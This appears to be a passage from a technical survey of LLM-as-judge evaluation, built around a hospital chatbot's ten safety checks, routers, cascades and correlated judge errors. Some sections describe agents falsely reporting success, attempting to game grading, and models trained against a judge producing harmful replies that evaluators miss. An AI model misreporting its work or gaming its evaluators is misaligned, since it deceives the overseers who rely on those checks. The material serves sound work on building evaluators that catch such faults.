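4. For each remaining fact, it writes Google queries, reads the results and decides whether they support the fact.

*HalluLens* (2025) reports that the original version ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, so a fairly weak model could do the work when given the search results. The answer's precision, P, is the share of its facts that are supported, as in FActScore. Its recall is R = min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported facts and K is the number a reader would want. The final score, F1@K, is 2PR/(P + R).

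The recall term stops an answer from scoring well on one safe statement, as it could under FActScore. But the term only counts facts, so if K is 10, an answer with just ten true statements about paracetamol would get a perfect score. The hospital would still need checks 1 to 7.

Later systems keep this design but change the details. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several, including VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims, and FaStFact, which skips some searches when the model is already confident. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adapted SAFE to clinical cases by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each case into a few searchable subquestions and combine the findings into one verdict.

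Zhang cites evidence that verdicts depend on which source the evaluator receives, and that a model may stick to what it learned in training when the source contradicts it. An open web search could easily find a page with less strict advice on ibuprofen than the hospital's. For check 8, the fact checker should therefore search only the leaflet and quote the passage that supports each statement.

### General models and models trained to judge

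A general model is the obvious first choice for most checks about meaning, because it needs no training data and the writer can change the check by editing the prompt. *Autorubric* reports a test in which Gemini 3 Flash matched the human label in 87 per cent of cases for factual accuracy, but in only 38 to 58 per cent for criteria with graded scales. It was within one level of the label in 85 to 93 per cent of the graded cases. These figures are a reason to prefer pass/fail checks where a clear threshold exists. They don't show that graded qualities are harder to judge, because a scale with more levels gives a judge more ways to be slightly wrong.

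The alternative is to fine-tune a model for judging, usually to get the accuracy of a large model from a small one. Developers start with questions, pairs of answers and the correct verdict on each pair. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a teacher model writes its reasoning and a verdict for each pair, and the new judge learns to imitate the examples with the correct verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the teacher's mistakes, by training the judge to prefer a correct judgement to an incorrect one on the same pair. Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, since the judge writes its own judgements and receives a reward when the verdict is correct.

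Singh and colleagues tested how well such judges cope with newer models and new questions. They used Olympiad-style maths problems and, separately, multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. Some pairs came from four weaker, mostly older models, which solved 17 to 26 per cent of the maths problems, and others from five stronger, mostly newer ones, which solved 42 to 50 per cent. The researchers trained three base models, of 8 to 24 billion parameters, with SFT, DPO and a combination of the two. That made nine judges for the older answers and nine for the newer ones. The results for maths, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

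| Comparison | Change in accuracy | Judges affected |
|---|---|---|
| Old judges on newer answers, compared with older answers | −6.2 to −0.9 | All 9 did worse |
| New judges on newer answers, compared with old judges | +0.3 to +7.6 | All 9 did better |
| New judges on older answers, compared with old judges | −3.3 to +2.1 | 6 did worse, 3 better |
| All judges on unseen questions, compared with training questions | −10.2 to +0.6 | 17 of 18 did worse |

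A judge's accuracy evidently depends partly on its familiarity with a model's answers. If the first row only reflected stronger models making subtler mistakes, judges trained on the newer answers should have found the older ones easier, but eight of the nine were less accurate on them. Further training can help. When Singh and colleagues gave the old DPO judges extra training on newer answers, the drop in accuracy from older to newer answers shrank from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points.

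The last row is more worrying for a hospital, whose patients constantly ask new questions. Even on training questions the judges saw fresh answers, so they hadn't just memorised verdicts, though they may have learned the solutions to those problems. The largest base model usually lost the most. These results are for choosing the correct answer from a pair, and a narrow check may stay accurate for longer. Checking whether a reply names paracetamol is the same task whichever model wrote it, but checking whether it sounds calm may not be if a new model expresses calm differently.

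### Does a specialist beat a generalist?

Whether a specialist judges better than a generalist often depends on how the generalist is used. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how well judges could tell which robot had made more progress in 500 pairs of videos. RoboReward-8B, a specialist trained on about 45,000 robot episodes, chose correctly 81.4 per cent of the time. Qwen 3.6 35B, a general model, chose correctly 70.8 per cent of the time when it wrote a score for each video in the usual way.

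Kwok and colleagues then used the general model's probabilities for each of 20 possible scores to calculate an average score, and repeated the process eight times. This separates videos that would otherwise tie. For instance, two videos may both get a 5, although the model gave a 4 a higher probability for one than for the other. Accuracy rose to 87.4 per cent, well above the specialist's. However, similar treatment also reduced the specialist's average error against human ratings from 1.11 to 0.72. The comparison therefore depends as much on how a judge's scores are read as on whether the judge was trained for the task, and the general model was also several times larger.

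*VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) describes a library for building judges from several model calls, and general models also did well in its tests. When judging whether 450 prompts were safe, GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored 96.0 per cent, compared with 95.1 for WildGuard and 90.4 for Llama Guard 3, both trained for moderation. GPT-4o's lead over WildGuard was only four prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 87.3, below both specialists, so the choice of general model mattered more than whether the evaluator was a general model or a specialist. At detecting unsupported answers to expert questions, GPT-4o scored 64.7 per cent and the specialist fact checker MiniCheck about 59, while a pipeline of GPT-4o calls reached 79.2. Kalra and Tang work for the company that makes the library, and all of these models are now old.

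Specialists have a clearer advantage in cost than in accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with inexpensive general models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 human-labelled verdicts from nine datasets. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. In 27 comparisons, Decider was significantly more accurate in eight and less accurate in five, while Jev was more accurate in four and less accurate in four. The general models cost 29 to 357 times as much as the decision models when they judged one check per call.

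Some of Decider's success may come from having been trained on labels from HelpSteer2, one of the sets on which it did best. A rule that always gave the same answer did almost as well on that set. Decision models also give no reasons, so a hospital that used one could see that a check had failed but not why.

### One model under ten prompts

Running ten prompts on the same model produces ten verdicts, which is enough to provide most of the inspection benefits that advocates claim. If each call contains only one check, the prompts may also limit the halo effect. But they add no knowledge or evidence, and a blind spot in the model can affect every check. A specialist in a stronger sense has different information, tools or training.

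The information available to the evaluator made a large difference in the experiments in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), which judged the work of a personal-assistant agent. In one task, the agent updated a spending report and told the user only that it had done so. The saved report gave $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent had retrieved gave $1,832.48. An evaluator that saw only the reply could not have found this error, whatever its prompt.

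Sanayei and colleagues tested several evaluators, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, on 2,586 human-labelled checks. They scored each on F1, which combines the share of failed checks it caught with the share of the failures it reported that were real. An evaluator that read only the agent's reply scored 0.65. One that could also inspect the files and data the agent left behind scored 0.92. The researchers' own evaluator, which could also read the log of the agent's actions, scored 0.96. The evaluators differed in other ways too, but removing the log from the researchers' own evaluator lowered its F1 by 0.15 on a smaller set of checks.

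Better information should also make an evaluator harder to fool. A model in training may learn to write a convincing report, but that doesn't change the log. Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in the agent's work, including false reports of success and attempts to game the grading. The evaluator that read only replies flagged 51 per cent of the faulty runs and 68 per cent of the clean ones, so it did worse than chance. With the log, the same evaluator flagged 84 per cent of the faulty runs and 13 per cent of the clean ones. The researchers' own system, which checks each claim against its source before using it, flagged 97 and 2 per cent.

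Tools make checks more exact and repeatable, but not always more accurate. When Sanayei and colleagues replaced their program for comparing exact values with a model call, F1 didn't change, partly because few claims needed such a comparison. On the evidence above, training evaluators differently mostly lowers cost. It may not make gaming much harder, because Rao and Callison-Burch found that differently trained judges often make the same mistakes.

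### Verifiers that vote

Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, used many narrow evaluators to choose between answers. A model writes n answers to a question. Each of m verifiers, which are general models with different prompts, approves or rejects every answer, and the system picks the answer with the most approvals. If b_v(o) is 1 when verifier v approves answer o and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

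score(o) = (1/m) Σ_v b_v(o).

Lifshitz and colleagues wrote 20 verifiers and used practice questions to select a subset for each subject. The verifiers differed in the aspect they checked, such as mathematical correctness or logical soundness, in their method, such as working step by step or trying edge cases, and in the model they ran on, either Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o-mini.

This vote and a reward model trained to score answers each chose from 16 answers per question, across eight answering models and four benchmarks. The vote did better in 21 of the 32 comparisons, worse in six and equally well in five. On competition maths, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.7 per cent right with one attempt, 61.7 per cent when the reward model chose the answer and 66.0 per cent when the verifiers voted. But GPT-4o did better with the reward model, getting 80.7 per cent right compared with 76.3 per cent with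 the vote.

Another experiment tested whether the variety of verifiers mattered by comparing a varied group with the single best verifier, asked the same number of times. On a general-knowledge benchmark, the varied group did 0.4 to 2.3 points better, but repeatedly asking the best verifier still produced at least half of the total gain. On 100 graduate-level science questions, variety helped one answering model by 8 points and hurt another by 6. Repeated voting therefore explains much of the benefit. The varied group also mixed models and methods, so the remaining gain may not come from splitting the question by aspect.

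A narrow verifier's vote can also be meaningless. In one example, a unit-conversion verifier approved a wrong solution because the problem contained no units.

Kwok and colleagues applied the idea with a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored attempts at programming tasks separately on whether they met the specification, whether their output had the right form, and whether the logs showed errors. Each criterion alone picked the successful attempt from a pair 75.2 to 76.4 per cent of the time, and their average did so 78.3 per cent of the time. Repeating an evaluation 16 times similarly raised accuracy from 74.7 to 77.5 per cent, so some of the gain from three criteria may again come from averaging. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) divides the work between agents with separate roles and ranks attempts by the verdict and by how many requirements the agents have verified, rather than by scores.

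### One call per check or one for the whole list

A system that uses a general model for several checks can put them all in one call or give each its own. Separate calls stop the verdict on one check from influencing the next, but they cost more and can leave out needed context. The evaluator in *Rubricon* (2026) receives only the response and one criterion, not the original question, on the assumption that every criterion is self-contained. Leaving out the question can cause errors even when the check is clear. Suppose the chatbot replies, "No, it isn't safe with your medicine." An evaluator for check 2 can't identify "it" as ibuprofen without the patient's question.

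Rao and Callison-Burch ran the three general models on the same 5,003 verdicts, both with a separate call for each check and with the whole list of checks at once. A judge that saw the whole list still gave a verdict on each check. Of the 27 comparisons, 16 showed that the two methods were within five points of each other, seven were inconclusive, and four showed a significant difference. On learners' essays, two judges were about 6 points more accurate with the whole list. On two other sets, separate calls were more accurate, by 5.3 points for one judge and 4.5 points for another.

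Switching between the two ways changed 12 to 24 per cent of verdicts, depending on the judge, even though overall accuracy was similar. Repeating the whole-list calls without switching changed 7 to 14 per cent. A team that switches should therefore expect some outputs to pass or fail differently, even if the average stays the same.

Making a separate call for each check took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for two of the judges and 1.2 times as much for the third. Rao and Callison-Burch think this is mostly because a judge has to write out its reasoning for every check either way. The cost rises faster when the evaluator has to look for evidence. Sanayei and colleagues group checks that are likely to need the same evidence into one session but still give each check its own verdict. Using a separate session for every check cost 63 per cent more and lowered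 F1 by 0.01.

Separate calls are a precaution rather than a reliable improvement. They make the most sense for a critical check, where it could be dangerous if the reply's other strengths swayed the evaluator. Checks that depend on the same passage can share a call.

### Evaluators for the ten checks

For the hospital, this suggests the following choices. Every model should see the patient's question as well as the reply.

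| Check | Evaluator | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bleeding risk (critical) | Strong general model, in its own call | Replies can word the warning in many ways, and a false pass is dangerous |
| 2. Advice against ibuprofen | General model, in its own call | The advice may depend on conditions elsewhere in the reply |
| 3. Paracetamol | Program, then general model | The program fails replies that contain no name for the drug, and the model confirms that the others recommend it |
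| 4. Two signs of bleeding | General model with the leaflet's list of signs | The list saves the model from deciding what counts as a sign |
| 5. Urgent help | Same call as check 4 | Both verdicts usually depend on the same sentences |
| 6. Keep taking the blood thinner | General model | "Don't stop your tablets" and "carry on as normal" may both pass |
| 7. Similar painkillers | General model with the leaflet's list of drugs | A reply may name a drug other than naproxen |
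| 8. Support from the leaflet | Fact checker that searches only the leaflet | It has to find evidence for every medical statement |
| 9. Calm tone | General model with rated examples, later perhaps a fine-tuned judge | Staff and patients must supply the standard, and training needs many of their ratings |
| 10. At most 200 words | Program | Counting is exact |

Most of these checks use a general model, and the fact checker probably runs on one too. If the hospital uses the same model throughout, the system is just one judge with several prompts, plus the programs and the search of the leaflet. A second model for check 1 would add some protection if it doesn't miss the same errors as the first.

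The hospital should fine-tune a judge for tone only if it has enough conversations to justify the cost of collecting ratings. It should test that judge on questions outside the training data, and again whenever it moves the chatbot to a new model.

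## Deciding which checks and evaluators to run

Patients ask the hospital's chatbot about parking, fasting before surgery and a child's fever as well as warfarin. A good reply about parking would fail check 3 because it doesn't name paracetamol. A router therefore decides which checks apply to each reply and which evaluator runs each check. Both decisions can save money, because the system runs fewer checks and uses its expensive evaluators only for the cases that need them.

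Hardly any studies measure how often a router leaves out a check that an output needed. Most of the evidence comes from routers that choose which judge gives an overall verdict. Some comes from routers that choose which model answers a user's query, as in expert orchestration, and this evidence can only suggest how a router that chooses checks might behave.

### Four kinds of router

The simplest router is a set of fixed rules, such as "if the conversation mentions a painkiller or a blood thinner, run checks 1 to 8". Staff can read such a rule, but because it matches words, it misses a patient who writes "my heart tablets". The rule should search both the question and the reply. A reply that omits the bleeding warning may not mention bleeding at all, so a router that reads only the reply could skip the check that would catch the omission. Searching only the question could miss a drug that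 appears only in the reply, for example if an answer about parking after an operation adds that ibuprofen helps with soreness.

A classifier can learn to recognise topics from examples instead of keywords. In *MoDEM*, Simonds, Kurniawan and Lau (2024) trained a small one to sort queries into health, maths, science, coding and "other", and to send each query to a model suited to that field. It chose the right field for 97 per cent of test queries from the datasets it had trained on, but for only 81 per cent of questions from an exam benchmark it hadn't seen. For questions that belonged under "other", it was right 53 per cent of the time, probably because a catch-all category has no clear definition. A classifier that chose checks instead of answering models would probably also do worst on unfamiliar questions.

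A language model can plan the evaluation by reading the conversation and listing the checks it needs. It may well understand "my heart tablets", but it adds a model call to every evaluation and may list different checks if it runs again. Choosing several items is also harder than choosing one category, according to Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025). The paper describes a router agent that sent each query to one or more specialist agents, such as one that searched the web and one that searched the company's documents. The router's accuracy rose from the 70s to the high 80s after engineers worked through the most damaging errors. The chance of an error also grows with the length of the list. If a planner is right about each of ten checks 98 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole list right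 for about 82 per cent of replies.

A router can also give each check a weight that depends on the prompt, instead of simply running or skipping it. This approach goes back to ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They argue that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe answer but hardly matters in a maths problem. ArmoRM works in three steps:

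1. A language model with 8 billion parameters rates the answer on 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.
2. Most of these ratings rise with the length of the answer, so the model subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each: r′_i = r_i − λ_i r_verbose. Wang and colleagues chose each λ_i so that r′_i had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.
3. A small *gating network*, g, reads the model's internal representation of the prompt, f(x), and returns 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The final score is

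R = g(f(x))ᵀ r′ = Σ_i g_i(f(x)) r′_i.

Suppose a reply scores 0.2 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, and only these two objectives matter. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which might suit a question about medicines, R is 0.41. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which might suit a maths problem, R is 0.83. The gating network learns these weights from pairs of answers, adjusting them until the preferred answer tends to get the higher R.

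On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0 and the conventional reward model it was built on scored 83.6. But ArmoRM was also trained on detailed ratings, so the gating network may not account for all of the improvement. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the inner workings of reward models, provides indirect evidence that the gating has an effect. It reports that the layer at which ArmoRM's preference is settled varies much more from pair to pair than in a model with a single score, as one would expect if the weights change with the prompt.

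This kind of router saves no computation, because ArmoRM calculates all 19 ratings every time. Its advantage is that anyone can still look up a rating that got almost no weight. The weights also depend only on the prompt, so an answer can't change how ArmoRM weighs it. But a dangerous remark about ibuprofen in a reply about parking wouldn't raise the weight on safety either.

### Cascades

A system can also run a cheap evaluator first and use its result to decide whether to run another. In this arrangement, called a *cascade*, the cheap evaluator returns a verdict and a confidence score, q. If q reaches a threshold τ, the system keeps the verdict. Otherwise, it sends the case to a stronger, more expensive judge and uses that judge's verdict instead.

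Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined a small reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons before it answers. They measured the reward model's uncertainty by how far each pair of answers was from the pairs it had trained on, rather than by how strongly it preferred one answer. Its preference will be weak when two answers are about equally good, but a stronger judge may not do any better on those pairs. A stronger judge is more likely to help when the pair is unlike the training data.

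Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used the decision model Jev as the cheap evaluator and GPT-6 Astra as the stronger judge, with the probability that Jev gave its own verdict as q. The results of both studies, in per cent, were:

| Cascade | Test pairs | Cheap evaluator alone | Share passed on | Cascade | Stronger judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench | 87.3 | 42.5 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
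| Reward model, then DeepSeek-R1 | RM-Bench | 68.0 | 44.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Jev, then GPT-6 Astra | RewardBench | 92.8 | 24.8 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Jev, then GPT-6 Astra | JudgeBench | 81.3 | 64.8 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| Jev, then GPT-6 Astra | Two new datasets | 76.1 | 74.2 | 90.2 | 90.2 |

Uncertainty helps identify the cases that need a stronger judge. When Xu and colleagues sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the stronger judge, accuracy was 89.1 per cent on RewardBench and 77.1 per cent on RM-Bench, well below the cascade's accuracy. The Jev cascade even beat GPT-6 on RewardBench, because the two judges made different mistakes and Jev usually had high uncertainty when it was wrong.

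The savings depend on how hard the cases are. The Jev cascade cost 27 per cent as much as GPT-6 alone on RewardBench and 67 per cent as much on JudgeBench, which contains harder questions about maths, code and logic. On the two new datasets it cost three quarters as much. A hospital that receives mostly routine questions would save more than one that receives mostly difficult ones.

A threshold that works on one kind of case may fail on another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, Li, Miao and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.7 using 96 pairs, of which only 32 came from JudgeBench. The cascade then scored 0.8 points above the stronger judge on RewardBench but 4.8 points below it on JudgeBench. They therefore recommend a stricter rule. For each labelled case i, let d_i be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. The rule accepts a threshold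 only if

d̄ − 1.645 s/√n ≥ −0.02,

where d̄ is the mean of the d_i, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of cases. This allows for bad luck in a small sample. With about 100 labels, it cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45 per cent to about 5 per cent.

### When the cheap evaluator is confidently wrong

A cascade can correct the cheap evaluator's errors only where that evaluator has low confidence. Li, Miao and colleagues tested this on pairs from RM-Bench in which the worse answer was written more elaborately. Jev's accuracy fell from 85.4 per cent when both answers had the same style to 76.6 per cent on these pairs, while GPT-6's fell only from 91.8 to 90.1 per cent.

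Jev's confidence also predicted its errors less well. Its AUROC fell from 0.839 on pairs with matching styles to 0.764 on the misleading pairs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With a threshold of 0.9, the cascade would still score 89.1 per cent on the misleading pairs, a point below GPT-6. But to match GPT-6, it would have to pass 76 per cent of them on.

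The effect can be more serious when the evaluator has to catch harm. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, cite the finding about misleading style and study the harmful responses that Jev confidently passes as safe. With a threshold of 0.93, Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2 per cent) this way, and none of them would have reached a stronger judge. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced that share to 1.9 per cent, but sent 63 per cent of all responses to the stronger judge, up from 19 per cent.

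Sending more cases to the stronger judge may not help if it makes the same mistakes as the first evaluator. Lee and colleagues also trained models with Jev's verdicts as part of the reward, then had people label the models' responses. Of ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, the stronger judge in their cascade, the old GPT-4o-mini, caught none. Newer and much stronger models caught at most one. Ten responses are a small sample, and training against Jev may have made them unusually hard to catch. Still, the hospital shouldn't put check 1 behind a confidence threshold, because a weaker evaluator may confidently pass a calm, well-written reply that wrongly approves ibuprofen.

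A router can also pick the judge before any evaluator has answered. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict from the question and two answers whether a judge should reason at length or answer at once. Reasoning helped most with maths and code. It helped little with safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes made verdicts worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. The router maximised accuracy while keeping the average cost within a budget. When that budget was four times the cost of answering at once, the router was 0.6 to 1.1 points more accurate than the best of three other routers.

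Such a router can exceed its computation budget when the cases change. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues gave extra weight in training to cases that needed a lot of computation or that the router handled badly. They trained versions on one dataset and tested them on another whose cases needed more computation. The version protected against heavy computation use stayed within its budget, but was less accurate than versions without that protection.

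### Choosing a panel for each output

Instead of choosing one judge, a router can choose several. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, selected a jury for each output from ten language models. For every judge and every quality, such as completeness, they trained a small model to predict whether the judge's score would be close to a human expert's. It based its prediction on features such as the text's length, readability and topic. The system then took the K judges with the highest predicted reliability, r_i, and averaged their scores with weights

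w_i = r_i / (r_1 + … + r_K).

This study comes closer than most to choosing an evaluator for each check, because the jury depends on the quality being judged. The system often chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge completeness, but rarely to judge whether the sources supported an answer. For judging support, it also avoided Gemini 2.0 Flash when an answer was long, because that model gave full marks to too many long answers that the sources didn't support.

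On the question of support, the scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.68 with those of human experts, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge, 0.58 for a plain average of all ten judges, and 0.65 for an average with fixed weights fitted to human scores. Choosing a jury for each answer therefore improved on fixed weights by 0.03. The method needs human scores to train on, and only some of what it learned carried over to new subjects.

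Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, chose judges for groups of outputs rather than for single ones. Their method starts with a set of labelled outputs and measures how much adding judge j to panel S would reduce the error of the panel's predictions:

g(j | S) = error(S) − error(S ∪ {j}).

The selection procedure adds judges one at a time to the panel that runs on all outputs, choosing the most useful each time, until no remaining judge reduces the squared error by at least 0.005. It then looks within each group of outputs for judges that help only in that group. The router must identify an output's group before calling those judges, so a group such as "replies that people found unsafe" is useless for routing.

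One test used LLMBar, a set of answer pairs that includes several kinds of trick. The method called 3.5 of the seven judges on average and was 73.3 per cent accurate, against 68.2 per cent for the best single judge and 66.9 per cent for a simple panel of all seven. But the improvement may come more from leaving out poor judges than from matching judges with groups. Requiring a larger gain before adding a judge cut the average to two calls and raised accuracy to 74.4 per cent. The assignments were also unstable. Even those that Zhu and colleagues list as typical appeared in only five or six of ten random divisions of the data.

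Routing mainly saved money in these tests. Zhu and colleagues compared it in ten settings with the best of several methods that call every judge and combine the verdicts. Calling every judge gave the lower error in nine settings and practically tied with routing in the tenth. It cost five to seven units per output, compared with 1.0 to 3.5 for the routed panels. Taking the best of several methods slightly favours the full panel, but a system that can afford to run every judge has little reason to expect better verdicts from a router.

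### What a routing error costs

Suppose only check 1 can catch a certain fault. If the router runs check 1 on 95 per cent of the replies with that fault, and the evaluator catches the fault in 90 per cent of the replies it receives, the system catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 per cent of these replies. Out of 1,000 faulty replies, the system catches 855, the evaluator wrongly passes 95, and the other 50 never reach the evaluator.

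The 95 per cent must be measured on faulty replies, because a strangely worded question may confuse both the chatbot and the router. If the router runs the check on 95 per cent of all replies about medicines but only 80 per cent of the faulty ones, the system catches 72 per cent of faults. No study reports the share of faulty replies on which a router runs the right check. The MoDEM classifier was right on 81 per cent of unfamiliar health questions. If a router did only that well on faulty replies, the system would catch 73 per cent of faults.

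Sending a check to an unsuitable evaluator usually misses fewer faults than skipping it. Suppose 90 per cent of faulty replies go to the right evaluator, which catches 90 per cent of faults, 5 per cent go to one that catches only 60 per cent, and the router skips the check on the rest. The system then catches 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 84 per cent. If the cheap evaluator in a cascade confidently passes 11.2 per cent of the faults, as Jev did with harmful responses, the cascade can catch at most 88.8 per cent, even with a perfect stronger judge. If the router also runs the check on only 95 per cent of faulty replies, that limit falls to about 84 per cent.

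Skipped checks are also harder to notice than wrong verdicts. When an evaluator wrongly passes check 1, the report shows "bleeding warning: pass", and a pharmacist who reads the reply can see that this is false. If the router skips the check, the report may show nine passes, all correct, and the pharmacist would have to remember that there should be a tenth. Skipping a check may also raise the score. A reply that passes every check except the first gets 9 out of 10 when the system runs them all, but 9 out of 9 when it skips check 1 and averages the rest.

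The usual accuracy figures don't reveal the problem either. A team that tests the evaluator for check 1 on the replies sent to that evaluator will find that it catches 90 per cent of faults, no matter how many others never reached it. Microsoft's engineers measured the later stages of their system only on correctly routed queries, so that the router's mistakes wouldn't count against those stages. This helps show which part needs repair, but the result for the whole system has to include the misrouted cases.

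### Guarding against skipped checks

The most direct remedy is to run critical checks on every reply. For check 1, the evaluator would need a third verdict, "not applicable", or it would fail every reply about parking. It could still give this verdict wrongly, but the mistake would appear in the report. The extra cost depends on how often the check applies. If a tenth of replies concern medicines, running check 1 on every reply takes ten times as many calls as running it only on those. In the tests by Li, Miao and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra cost about $12 per 1,000 verdicts, so running one critical check on 100,000 replies would cost about $1,200.

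A general fallback judge can look for faults that the other checks don't cover. It reads the question and the reply and answers one broad question, such as "Could this reply harm the patient?" If it caught half of the faults that the system in the first example missed, the share caught would rise from 85.5 to about 93 per cent. But the hospital would pay for another call per reply, and if the judge wrongly failed 3 per cent of good replies, staff would have to read 30 extra replies for every 1,000 good ones. The fallback judge should run on every reply, not just those that the router can't classify. The MoDEM classifier did worst on the "other" category, so a router might well send a strange question to the wrong specialists instead of the fallback.

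Logging takes almost no resources. For every reply, the system can list all ten checks and record whether each one ran, which evaluator answered it and, if it didn't run, which rule or prediction excluded it. Zhu and colleagues' method keeps a similar record, which shows that each unused judge's measured benefit was too small. A log makes skipped checks visible, though it doesn't catch faults by itself. If check 1 normally runs on 10 per cent of replies and drops to 4 per cent after an update, someone should find out why.

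To learn how often the router is wrong, the hospital has to run the checks that the router skipped. *LLMRouter* (2026) describes how developers already do something similar for routers that choose between answering models. They send every query to every candidate model and score all the answers, which shows what each choice would have achieved. The hospital could run all ten checks on a random sample of replies. If the router normally runs four checks per reply, doing this for 2 per cent of replies adds only 3 per cent to the number of checks.

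However, a random audit needs many replies to find a rare fault. Suppose 1 per cent of replies have a fault that check 1 should catch, and the router skips the check on 5 per cent of those. Then only one reply in 2,000 has a fault that is missed because the router skipped the check, and the hospital would need to audit about 6,000 replies for a 95 per cent chance of including one. It is much easier to count how often the router skips a check that applies, whether or not the reply is faulty. If check 1 applies to 10 per cent of replies and the router skips it on 5 per cent of those, an audit of 1,000 replies should find about five such errors. People should also read some of the audited replies, since running every check can't reveal faults that the evaluators miss.

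With only ten checks, the hospital may be better off with little routing. One rule could pick out conversations that mention medicines or symptoms, and every check could run on those, with "not applicable" as a possible verdict. A more elaborate router becomes worthwhile when a system has hundreds of checks, or when some of its evaluators are too expensive to run on every reply.

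## Overlapping evaluators and shared errors

Evaluators can overlap because their checks measure the same thing. For example, a missing bleeding warning fails checks 1, 4 and 5, so it counts three times. Evaluators can also make the same mistakes. Suppose the chatbot replies, "A few days of ibuprofen should be fine, but watch out for bruising", and the hospital runs check 1 on two models to be safe. If both models misclassify the remark about bruising as a warning about bleeding, both pass the reply, and their agreement makes the wrong verdict look reliable.

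The hospital can deal with double counting by merging checks or lowering their weights, and rubric writers can filter out some overlapping checks at the start. Neither step helps when evaluators share mistakes, so the hospital also needs evaluators that fail on different replies.

### Why a panel needs independent errors

The argument for using many judges goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, each give the right verdict with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

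P = Σ_{k > n/2} C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. If p is above one half, P approaches 1 as the panel grows. With p = 0.7, three judges are right 78 per cent of the time and nine are right 90 per cent of the time.

If the nine judges always err on the same replies, however, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge. Judges can share errors without influencing each other, because some replies are harder to judge than others. Suppose each judge is right on 80 per cent of plain replies but only 30 per cent of misleading ones, and a fifth of replies are misleading. Each judge is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. On the misleading replies, the majority is right about 10 per cent of the time, and adding judges lowers that figure.

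A formula from survey sampling gives the size of the loss. If each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the average of n judges has an error of variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The number of independent judges that would do equally well is therefore

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten judges with an error correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can't raise the figure above 1/ρ, which is 2. The same formula weakens the statistical argument for rewards built from rubrics. Sixteen independent checks would cut the typical error to a quarter of a single check's, but sixteen with an error correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to only four independent checks and cut it to half.

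The formula covers only errors that vary from one output to the next. If every judge marks ten points too low, their average is also ten points too low, whatever the correlation. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark Portuguese school essays out of 1,000, and eleven of them were harsher than the human markers. The average of all twelve would still be about 88 points below the human marks.

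### How often language models share errors

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a judge's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common human label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

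Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent accuracy by majority vote. The actual vote reached 72.0 per cent, and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. On two similar datasets the best judge beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But identifying the best judge requires labelled data, so a vote may still be sensible for a team that has none.

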